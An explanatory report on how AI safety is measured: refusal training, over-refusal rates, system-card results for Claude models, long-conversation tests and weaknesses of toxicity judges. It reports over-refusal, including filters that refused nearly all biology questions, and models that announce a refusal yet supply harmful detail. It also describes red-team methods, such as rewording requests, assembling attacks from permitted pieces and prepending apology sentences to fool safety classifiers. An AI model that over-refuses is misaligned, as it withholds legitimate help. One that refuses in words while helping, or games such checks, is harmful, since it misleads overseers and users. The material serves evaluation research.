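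Much of the protection fails on toxic prompts. Mistral's tuned model still wrote toxic text for about four in five of them. The absolute reduction for Llama 3.1 was nonetheless twice as large on toxic prompts (36 percentage points) as on non-toxic ones (18 points), because the base rate was much higher. A writer could therefore use the same two rows to make the tuning look good or bad.

A near-zero score such as "0.01% toxic" applies only to the test that produced it. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) used prompts from ToxiGen as a stress test for four tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and classed between 33.7% and 39.5% of the replies as toxic. All four models are newer than Llama 2 and had been through alignment training. The set-ups presumably differed in how they presented the prompts and scored the replies, so the gap doesn't show that Meta's safeguards got worse.

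All the models in the table are small and date from 2024 or earlier. The direction of the effect probably holds for the much larger models on sale in late 2026, but there is no good reason to expect the percentages to be the same.

### What happens inside a refusal

The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making the first token less likely makes the whole reply less likely. Suppose a model would begin a forbidden answer with the word "First" half the time, and refusal training cuts that to one time in 2,000. Every forbidden answer that opens with that word becomes a thousand times less likely, even if training doesn't change the probabilities of later words.

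Much of the probability that "First" loses goes to openings such as "I'm sorry, but". Those words then become part of the text that the model continues. In the training examples, an apology usually comes before an explanation or an offer of other help and rarely before a recipe, so the opening makes a recipe less likely at each later step. Developers often reward one style of refusal, which makes the opening even more uniform. For GPT-4, OpenAI used automated graders that could distinguish refusals in the desired style from evasive or rambling ones.

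A model can begin its reply with a refusal and still go on to produce harmful text. Red teamers working for Meta reported that early versions of Llama 2 would call a request inappropriate and then explain how to carry it out. According to the paper *Llama 2*, later versions stopped doing this.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) examined how the standard opening of a refusal affects a model. They used base models, so that no earlier safety training would interfere, and trained each on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. A typical safe reply had a stock refusal sentence followed by a rationale explaining what was wrong with the request. They used the same requests for every model, but trained some models on replies with both parts, some on only the refusal sentence and some on only the rationale.

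They measured how concentrated each model's choice of first token was, using entropy. If the possible first tokens have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Four equally likely openings give an entropy of 2 bits. If one opening has a probability of 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. Llama 3.1 8B had lower first-token entropy after training on replies with both parts than after training on rationales alone, both for harmful requests and for harmless requests that sounded harmful. The stock sentence therefore made the model's opening more predictable, sometimes when it should not have been.

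The stock sentence greatly increased over-refusal. Llama trained on the stock sentence plus a rationale answered only 39% and 41% of the harmless but alarming requests on two test sets, while the version trained on rationales alone answered 71% and 60%. When asked how to blow up a balloon, the first version apologised and declined, and the second gave instructions. Both versions complied with only 2% to 6% of the truly harmful requests, depending on the test. For Mistral 7B, dropping the stock sentence raised compliance with harmful requests from 0–1% to 4–6%.

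Two further experiments suggest that repeated wording causes the problem more than refusal does. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every rationale, Llama answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests in the two sets, although the phrase is not a refusal. When they replaced the single stock refusal with 15 differently worded ones, it answered 55% in both sets. The model seems to easily associate a fixed opening with a surface feature of the request, such as the word "shoot".

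The researchers also tested that idea by adding the refusal sentence only to training replies whose requests contained a chosen word. With "shoot" as the word, the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%, while its answers to questions about drugs or stealing did not change. But the share of harmless money questions it answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower whichever word the researchers had chosen, so something other than the word itself contributed to that drop.

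These experiments show how a stock opening affects the decision to refuse, but they do not measure how strongly the opening steers the rest of the reply. The models also learned from only a few hundred safety examples, far fewer than a commercial model gets. Still, the experiments show that a model can withhold harmful help without a standard apology, which fits with the results for safe completion.

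### The ability that remains

A model that refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous bacterium may or may not know how, and the difference matters if its safeguards fail. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, measured this difference by comparing released models with copies that no longer had working safeguards. They tested models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 families, with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters.

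They measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge they used multiple-choice questions on biology that bears on weapons. The questions themselves are innocuous, so models rarely refuse them, and the researchers read off the option with the highest probability in any case. For willingness they used 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and had an automated grader judge whether the model complied. They multiplied the two results:

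effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is a model's score without safeguards minus its score as released, where the score is accuracy multiplied by the share of dangerous requests the model complies with. For example, a released model with 85% accuracy that complies with 5% of dangerous requests would score 0.04. If removing the safeguards raised compliance to 95% and left accuracy unchanged, the score would be 0.81 and the gap 0.77.

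The Llama 3 results were similar to that example. Released models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while copies without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, complying much more often than the other released models. Accuracy ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it.

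This is strong evidence that refusal training suppresses a behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place. It is also good evidence that the training causes the refusals, since the models had the knowledge to answer. The gap between models with and without safeguards widened with size, because larger models contain more knowledge but refuse about as reliably. A developer that reports only the refusal rate of its released model will therefore miss more of what the model could do without safeguards as its models get larger.

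The product is a rough estimate of danger, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Picking the right answer from four options is much easier than writing instructions that work, and a model might do worse on dangerous questions than on the innocuous ones that stand in for them. Nobody checked whether the compliant answers were correct. The researchers' summary, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), adds that their datasets are small by design and may not reveal everything a model can do. The released models' low compliance was also measured on plain requests that made no attempt to get round the safeguards.

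### What else changes between the versions

Tuning teaches a model to act as an assistant as well as to be safe, which can distort the comparison with its base version in either direction. On a sentence-completion test, the base model continues an insult because it only continues text, while the tuned model may comment on the insult or ask what the user wants. Some of the drop in toxicity then comes from the tuned model doing a different task. On a test made of harmful requests, a base model may fail to answer the question. A grader would count that as harmless, so the comparison would understate the effect of refusal training.

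Length also complicates these comparisons, because a model that writes less has fewer chances to write something harmful. Jain and colleagues suspected that one small multilingual model had a low toxicity score because its continuations were short and poor, averaging 96 characters compared with 524 for GPT-3.5. Meta found a similar pattern when human raters judged Falcon, whose brief answers rarely broke the rules but were also rarely helpful.

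InstructGPT had plenty of instruction training but was no less toxic than GPT-3 by default. Hawkins and colleagues further trained six tuned models on a harmless set of questions and tasks, and toxic output rose in five of them. The rate for Google's Gemma 2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%, above the base model's 5.0%. Learning to follow instructions evidently does not make a model safe, and more instruction training can undo earlier safety training. These results and Meta's experiment on the amount of safety data make it hard to credit general instruction training with most of the reductions in the table.

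Comparing a released model with a copy without safeguards avoids much of this, because both versions can hold a conversation. A smaller problem is that removing safeguards can make the model worse in other ways. In some of FAR.AI's copies, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 percentage points. But compliance with dangerous requests also rose in copies where that quality barely changed, so the damage cannot explain the main result.

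Outside researchers can seldom get a helpful-only version trained by the developer, which would be the closest match to the safeguarded model. Microsoft has not released even the base versions of its Phi models, so Hawkins and colleagues could not include them in their base-model comparison. Companies that sell access to their models over the internet rarely offer the public an unsafeguarded version. Developers of open models could publish results for both versions, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that they typically test only the safety-trained one before release. Meta said it had evaluated Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks but did not report its methods or results.

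## How models answer requests for harmful text

Testers check whether a model will help with a harmful task, such as forging a prescription, by sending requests that the developer's policy forbids and grading the replies. A toxicity score is a poor measure of this because advice on forgery can be polite. Testers also send acceptable requests on the same subjects to check whether the model refuses too much.

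Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1, which it released in September 2026, with and without a system prompt, and reported where the model had become worse. Without a system prompt, the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests. With the system prompt from the consumer site claude.ai, it did so for 99.53%. The model did worse in long conversations. Without the system prompt, it behaved appropriately throughout only 60% of those about suicide and self-harm.

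### Single requests

In a single-turn test, the model receives one message and a grader judges one reply. Anthropic sends harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The model can pass by refusing, redirecting the user or answering only an innocent part of the question. Anthropic also sends acceptable requests in the same areas and languages and counts how often the model declines to engage with them. A third set contains requests in which the user's purpose is unclear.

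| Model | Harmless replies, no system prompt | Harmless replies, claude.ai | Over-refusal, no system prompt | Over-refusal, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | not offered there | 0.03% | not offered there |

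The scores in the first column are all high, so the differences between models are easier to see in the failure rates. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests and Opus 5 on 3.66%, which means Fable 5.1, the newer model, gave about 46% more harmful replies. The margins of error, 0.73 percentage points for Fable 5.1 and 0.16 for Opus 5, are too small to explain the gap.

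On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 rises from last place to nearly tied with Fable 5 for first. The system prompt cut its failure rate by 91%, from 5.33% to 0.47%, but cut Opus 5's by only 60%. Fable 5.1 may follow safety instructions more closely, or its failures may have been of a kind that instructions can easily prevent. We can't tell which from the scores alone. But a company could make the same model look like the worst of the group or one of the two best by choosing which configuration to report.

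The figures without a system prompt are a better guide to the effect of training, while those with one are closer to what a visitor to claude.ai would see. Companies that build on the model write their own system prompts, and a company that leaves out safety instructions may get results closer to the figures without a system prompt.

Scores from different system cards are a poor basis for tracking progress. Anthropic routinely updates its tests, so an older model can have different scores in successive cards. In February 2026, it also introduced harder safeguard tests for Claude Opus 4.6. A drop in the published rate between a 2025 and a 2026 model could therefore result from harder questions alone. The table avoids this problem because all its scores come from the same card.

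### Where Fable 5.1 got worse

Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs, and less of it came from requests about disordered eating and targeted violence. In a typical failure, the model refused the explicit request but then gave practical details about something close to it. In one test, the model declined to name a dose for injection but described in detail how to make an injection safer.

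People can disagree about whether that reply is harmful. Public health services give drug users similar advice to reduce the risk for those who will inject anyway. Many of the failed replies discouraged drug use, and Anthropic says it grades this test conservatively. But the procedural detail can also help a beginner who would otherwise have been put off. A count of refusals would have missed the problem, because the model did refuse the user's request.

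Other Anthropic models show the same pattern. Anthropic had found that Opus 5's replies in some harm-reduction contexts were longer and more detailed than desirable. Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5 on single requests, again mainly because of requests about illegal drugs. Anthropic's models may be getting more forthcoming about drugs, a subject where the line between acceptable and harmful replies is hard to draw. That would also fit with their very low over-refusal rates.

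A system prompt can reduce harmful replies on a single topic, such as disordered eating. Without one, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 95.69% of risky requests on this topic, such as those for dangerously low calorie targets or ways to hide restricted eating, compared with 97.88% for Fable 5. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's rate rose to 99.43%. The site's system prompt includes an instruction to avoid precise diet figures when a conversation contains signs of an eating disorder, and it lists a working helpline in place of one that has closed.

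Anthropic's policy experts also read conversations about disordered eating and found changes that the single-turn score could not detect. When users described bingeing or purging, Fable 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to give personal figures, such as daily calorie needs, without being asked. It still tended to calculate such figures for users who were restricting their food, usually to persuade them to eat more. It also commented more readily on a user's health from a photograph of their body. The system prompt reduced both faults.

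### The cost in refused requests

Fable 5.1 refused none of the acceptable requests without a system prompt and 0.34% of them on claude.ai. Every model in the table that Anthropic offers on the site refused more acceptable requests there, so the safety instructions increase over-refusal. Sonnet 5's over-refusal rate rose from 0.59% to 1.54%.

Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how many acceptable requests there are for each harmful one. For Fable 5.1, the system prompt prevents 4.86 harmful replies per 100 harmful requests and causes 0.34 unnecessary refusals per 100 acceptable ones. If the acceptable requests outnumber the harmful ones by r to 1, the number of unnecessary refusals for each harmful reply prevented is

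0.34r / 4.86 ≈ 0.07r

At 14 to 1, the two effects are about equal in number. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives a break-even point of less than 3 to 1, so its system prompt had a worse trade-off. The acceptable requests in this test all touch on sensitive subjects. Requests for recipes or spreadsheet formulas would presumably draw far fewer refusals, so they should not count toward r. The two effects can also differ in seriousness when they are equal in number. Preventing a plan for a stabbing probably justifies refusing one question about contraception, but it might not justify refusing a hundred.

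A score of 0% also applies only to the requests in the test. On a separate test of political even-handedness, which pairs requests from opposing viewpoints, Fable 5.1 declined 2.1% of requests without a system prompt. Mythos 5 had declined 5.1%, although its over-refusal rate on the main test was only 0.03%. Some of these requests asked the model to write a humorous story arguing a political position or to try to persuade the user.

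The largest discrepancy comes from filters. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes outside organisations' tests of Fable 5 as a finished product. The evaluators for Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Vals AI, a testing company, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's over-refusal rates for the same model were 0.01% and 0.59%.

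Both sets of figures can be right, because Anthropic ran its over-refusal test without production filters, while the outside testers used the model with the filters on. When a filter flagged a question, the system switched to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, sometimes in the middle of a task. The tester could still get an answer, but not from the model being evaluated. Vals AI therefore published two scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

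Anthropic later loosened the filters. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update reduced biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic expected users to see far fewer switches when asking about everyday matters such as lab results or symptoms. The size of the cut suggests that the original filter caught many people with ordinary questions. Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters also block fewer acceptable requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Anthropic says it kept a wide safety margin because Fable 5.1 is more capable at cyberattacks.

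A near-zero over-refusal rate for the model does not mean a near-zero rate for the product. The model's rate is useful for judging the side effects of refusal training, but a biology teacher deciding whether to pay for a subscription should look at the product's rate.

### Long conversations

Anthropic uses multi-turn conversations to test whether a model keeps to its judgment when a user argues, changes the subject or reveals a purpose little by little, which a single-turn test cannot show. Its policy experts describe an imaginary user, including the person's aims and tactics, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes that user's messages. The tested model replies, and a grader assesses the conversation using a rubric for its topic. The appropriate response rate is the share of conversations in which every reply was appropriate.

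| Topic, Fable 5.1 | Single requests, no system prompt | Single requests, claude.ai | Long conversations, no system prompt | Long conversations, claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% | 60% | 94% |
| Child safety | 99.90% | 99.98% | 84% | 100% |
| Elections | 99.67% | 100% | 90% | 88% |

Conversation length alone does not easily explain the large drop from 99.30% to 60% on suicide and self-harm. If each reply had an independent 0.7% chance of failing, the share of conversations without a failure would fall to 60% only after about 73 replies (0.993⁷³ ≈ 0.60). Two other differences between the tests probably matter more. The simulated user tries to steer the model, and "appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless".

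The replies that Anthropic's experts criticised fit this explanation. Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, which implicitly endorses it as a way of coping. It sometimes agreed with users' fears about seeking help, or slightly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The same replies always discouraged self-harm and directed the user towards human support. A clinician might well object to such a reply even if a grader looking for dangerous instructions would pass it.

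The experts also saw improvements over Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 was more likely to ask directly whether a user was having suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish these from urges to self-harm without suicidal intent. It did not promise that calls to a crisis line would always stay confidential, which could be false if the line contacted emergency services.

These changes barely show in the score, which has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. If that is the usual 95% margin, the sample was only about 50 conversations. Mythos 5 scored 54% and Opus 5 scored 69%, so the test cannot reliably rank Fable 5.1 against either. The rise to 94% on claude.ai, with a margin of 7 points, is too large to dismiss as chance.

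Before launch, Anthropic added wording to the claude.ai system prompt to address the faults its experts had found. Under the new wording, the model should not describe self-harm as effective, even when the user does. Under an earlier instruction, it should not suggest substitutes for self-harm that involve physical discomfort. Anthropic had previously reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm, and had largely addressed them by updating the same prompt.

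The remedy evidently works, but any other product that uses the model benefits only if its developer writes similar instructions. Anthropic encourages developers to do so where users may be in distress, but a small company that builds a companion app may not know that it needs to.

The child safety results follow a similar pattern. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 reliably refused openly abusive requests, but in some long conversations it accepted a user's claim of an academic or protective purpose and gave too much detail about how abusers approach children. The system prompt strongly reduced this behaviour, and the model passed every test conversation on claude.ai. Without the prompt, it scored 84%, which is within the margin of error of the scores for other recent Claude models.

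The system prompt made no clear difference on elections. The score was 90% (±5 points) without it and 88% (±6 points) with it. Opus 5 scored 91% in both settings. The site's system prompt seems to help most where Anthropic has identified a specific fault and written an instruction about it.

A model can refuse a request repeatedly and still help with it. In one conversation about elections, a simulated user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. Fable 5.1 declined each time, but while declining it described how someone could construct such a list. It did better in another conversation, when asked for a scene in a novel involving a deceptive phone call about polling places. It engaged with the story but left out the script of the call, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

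In long conversations, Fable 5.1 did worse than Mythos 5 on tracking and surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism, and about as well on the other topics. Reviewers noticed that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed limits it had already set. It was also slightly more likely than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. These observations do not identify what in the model's training made such failures more likely.

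Improving a model's responses on one topic does not guarantee improvement on others. Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but it handled those about surveillance and influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) worse.

### Other languages and ordinary-looking tasks

Anthropic runs single-turn tests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and combines the results into one headline rate. Pooling can hide a serious weakness. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of requests in each language, a model could give harmless replies to 98% of requests in six languages and only 75% in the seventh, and still average 94.7%. Jain and colleagues found large differences between languages in their toxicity tests, with Hindi among the worst. A Hindi speaker would therefore learn more from a separate Hindi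 score than from the pooled one.

The list also leaves out most of the world's languages, including Spanish, Bengali and Swahili. Safety training in one language may carry over to others, but a high average across the seven listed languages does not show how much carries over to the rest.

A person who asks a model to translate a violent movement's recruitment leaflet already has the harmful text, but the translation lets new readers understand it. That may be what the movement needs, though a police analyst or a historian could send the same request. A tester has to decide whether the translation counts as harmful, and it would pass under a rubric that covers only new harmful ideas.

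For Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a test of influence operations. One task is to adapt a government's propaganda for audiences in other places. Others look like routine office work, such as debugging code, editing copy or sorting posts, and the simulated user reveals the deceptive purpose only gradually. The test has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each. Help towards a harmful outcome counts as harmful even if the model stops before finishing the task.

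In one scenario, Fable 5.1 helped write the messages for a social media campaign, which was legitimate work. It declined to invent account histories or produce a coordinated posting schedule, which would have made the accounts look like independent people. This is a reasonable place to stop, but the model had to recognize what the separate pieces were for. OpenAI has worked on the same problem and says that GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol in serious cases where the danger comes from the wider context and isn't stated in any single request.

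Models that act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, need separate tests because they can take harmful actions as well as write harmful text. Anthropic gives its coding agent 61 malicious requests, such as one for software that secretly monitors someone, and 61 requests that are acceptable or dual-use, meaning they could serve good or bad purposes. It runs each request ten times, for 1,220 trials in all. Fable 5.1 refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Of the models Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with the acceptable and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused the malicious requests least often.

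### Why outside tests can find much more harm

In November 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.47% of single harmful requests. These figures are for different companies' products, so they cannot show which is safer. But Anthropic's own data show how a gap this large can arise between a watchdog's result and a developer's even when both have tested carefully.

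Advice about alcohol or dieting that is acceptable for an adult may be harmful for a 13-year-old. Claude.ai admits only adults, so Anthropic's results for the site are not meant to describe how the model treats children. ChatGPT has users under 18, and OpenAI says that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries to them more consistently than Sol did. This claim is relative, so it could be true whether 4% or 40% of replies to children were harmful.

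The rate of harmless replies also varies by topic. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless replies to 99.90% of single harmful requests about child safety and 99.67% of those about elections, but only 95.69% of those about disordered eating. Because its overall rate was 94.67%, at least one other policy area must have scored lower. A campaign group worried about teenagers might reasonably concentrate on drugs, dieting and self-harm. The model would score worse on that group's test than on one that also covered elections, even if its replies to the shared questions were the same.

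The scoring rule can make an even larger difference. On suicide and self-harm, 99.30% of single replies were harmless, but only 60% of long conversations were appropriate throughout. A reply that urges someone to call a helpline but also agrees that self-harm brings relief might pass a test for dangerous instructions and fail a clinical test. Two reports can therefore reach different results without either being wrong, because their rubrics differ.

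Product settings are the easiest difference to overlook. Adding a system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failures on single requests by more than 90%, and filters also change the results. A watchdog that tests the consumer product measures the combined effect of all its safeguards. A researcher who tests the model through the API may miss several of them, and will usually find more harmful replies and fewer unnecessary refusals.

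A test of the actual product with simulated child users is more relevant to a parent than an average over 16 policy areas. The test is weaker evidence about refusal training, because a harmful reply could result from a fault in the model, a missing instruction or a failure to recognise that the user was a child.

### Persistent users

A user who gets a refusal can try again. If every harmful request had Fable 5.1's average risk of getting a harmful reply, and attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one harmful reply for 42% of requests without a system prompt and 4.6% on claude.ai. The true shares are probably much lower, because failures tend to cluster on certain requests while the model refuses others almost every time. But these figures assume that the user only repeats the same request. A determined person learns from each refusal and changes approach, which can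 raise the chance of a harmful reply well above the average.

Developers therefore test their models against people and programs that repeatedly try to get round the safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests of this kind for cybersecurity, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a reduction of about 79%, which OpenAI attributes to new training techniques. Some of the remaining replies may have been useless to an attacker, and OpenAI uses filters after the model to catch others. Even so, someone who can make hundreds of attempts may still get harmful replies.

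Anthropic tests the model and its filters together. In one test, an attacking program can call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times while pursuing a specific goal on an isolated computer system. Software checks whether the program has achieved the goal, so nobody has to judge whether a reply sounds dangerous. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

Three outside companies also tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to try 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and obtained useful answers to only two, both dual-use. These results are impressive, but Anthropic has built particularly strong filters for cybersecurity, so the results do not show how the model would perform under equal effort on other topics, such as illegal drugs.

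Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours testing Fable 5.1 and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never obtained a complete working attack from the model alone. They reported 11 possible breaches, one of which was permitted work on fixing a vulnerability. Six of the other ten sessions produced no working attack. In the remaining four, the testers obtained one only after much manual effort and with a second, less capable model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1.

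In those ten sessions, the testers relied on requests that Anthropic's policy allows. A grader who judged each reply separately would have found few or no harmful ones, and the harmless response rate would have stayed close to 100% while the testers assembled an attack. Low rates of harm in single replies are therefore weak evidence about what a skilled and patient person can achieve. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits and investigates for Congress, likewise reported in November 2026 that persistent testers could still get harmful help from AI models.

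## Checking who or what judges the text harmful

Every measured rate of harmful text depends on a judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier, a language model with a rubric or a person. All of them make mistakes. When harmful replies are rare, most of the replies flagged by even a good judge can be harmless, though such mistakes matter little when half the replies are harmful.

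### Word lists and toxicity classifiers

The cheapest way to judge whether text is harmful is to check it against a word list. A program flags any text that contains a listed word. It gives the same result every time, but it ignores meaning. The creators of C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, dropped every page containing a word from a list compiled to keep a search engine's suggestions clean. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), the list included "sex". *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) gives examples of news sentences that contain commonly blocked words. One is simply a question about whether gays and lesbians lack political power.

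For chatbots, the worse fault of word lists is that they miss harmful text made of ordinary words. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five versions each, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Their autograder rated 8% to 13% of the replies harmful on average, depending on the version. A detector that searched for fixed strings flagged fewer than 1%.

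A toxicity classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so it can recognise insults that are not on any word list. Perspective API, which *RealToxicityPrompts* used for scoring, is the best known. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered it free since 2017, and it scores a text in about a tenth of a second. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the classifier and collected its known faults. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. The classifier gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a model could look safer in Hindi only because the classifier missed the abuse. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, which was enough for the short continuations tested in 2020, but many chatbot answers are far longer.

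Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored the prompts in *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on another benchmark. Toxicity rates from different years may therefore not be comparable, even if the prompts and the name of the tool are the same. Nobody will be able to rerun the old measurements after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service.

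### Autograders and people

An autograder reads the request, the reply and a written rubric, then gives a verdict and often a reason. It can recognise instructions for a crime even when they are politely worded, and testers can change the policy by editing the rubric. It costs more than a classifier but far less than a person. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of what its users see. The labels cost about 95% less than human review and arrive within a day instead of days or weeks. In internal tests, the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy. Pinterest grades posts and images, not chatbot replies, but the cost difference is probably similar.

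Some autograders refuse to grade the worst material. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, tried four models as judges, and one of them, Fanar, had a safety filter that blocked a disproportionate number of the bad cases. If testers drop ungraded replies, the reported rate of harm will be too low.

Human raters are still the usual standard for checking the other judges, although grading exposes them to disturbing text. But a layperson may not notice that a stated dose is wrong, and no rater who sees only the text can spot advice that is dangerous because of the user's circumstances.

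### Harmful replies that open with a refusal

Many companies and researchers use safety classifiers, which are fairly small language models trained to label text as harmful or harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe* (August 2026), Feng, Zang and colleagues showed that a single polite sentence can mislead these classifiers. They put a refusal, such as "I apologize, but I cannot fulfill your request", in front of each of 282 harmful replies from a standard test set and left the rest of the reply unchanged. As a control, they inserted sentences that refused nothing, such as "The capital of France is Paris."

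The table shows the share of the 282 replies that each classifier flagged at first but passed after at least one of three insertions.

| Safety classifier | Refusal phrases | Control sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
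| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard initially caught only 67% of the harmful replies, and the apologetic refusal alone reduced that to about 30%. The words "I apologize" flipped 7% of WildGuard's verdicts, while the full refusal sentence flipped 38%. On a second test set, refusals at the end of the reply flipped 59%.

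The training data may explain this. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, none labelled "harmful". In GuardReasoner's set, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) have that label. Developers often build such sets by having safety-trained models write the harmless replies and models without safety training write the harmful ones. A classifier can then score well in training by treating "I cannot" as proof that a reply is safe. The two Nemotron classifiers were trained on a wider range of safe replies, including ones that redirect the user, and refusal phrases affected them little more than the control sentences did. This comparison doesn't prove the cause, because the classifiers also differ in other ways. Switching off a small set of internal components in seven of the classifiers cut the average flip rate from 16.4% to 3.4%, with little change in accuracy on unaltered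 replies.

Larger general-purpose judges have a similar weakness. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant that apologetic wording could flip these judges' safety preferences by up to 98%.

Feng and colleagues added the refusals themselves, so their flip rates do not show how often a classifier misjudges real replies. But real models do refuse and then help, as early versions of Llama 2 did, and as Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes did when asked about drugs. Detecting such replies matters most when testing refusal training.

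Counting refusals does not solve the problem, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then carry out the request, or do the reverse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues therefore took 3,200 replies that 16 models gave to harmful requests and classified each by what it did. They found that 77% of replies did not comply, 17% complied fully and 4% complied partly. Most of the rest never reached the user because a filter blocked the request.

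Of the replies that did not comply, 39% supplied something else of substance, such as information or guidance. The researchers recorded this material but did not grade it, so a reply in this group could be an exemplary safe completion or could give the user half of what they wanted. Compliance is also not always harmful. The models declined only 47% of requests for specialised advice on subjects such as medicine and law, where a careful answer may hurt nobody.

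Searching for stock phrases has also become a less reliable way to find refusals. Among OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024, more than 90% of refusals included an apology. By early 2026 the figure was between 0% and 4%, so a program that looks for "sorry" would now miss nearly all refusals.

### How far raters agree

Testers usually defend an autograder by reporting how often it agrees with people. Raw agreement can mislead when harm is rare, because two raters who call almost everything harmless will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

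κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues had two autograders from different companies label 250 replies. One flagged 21 and the other flagged 19, and they agreed on 95.2% of the replies. Raters who flagged at random at those rates would agree on about 85.3%, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.67, which is decent but much less impressive than the raw 95.2%.

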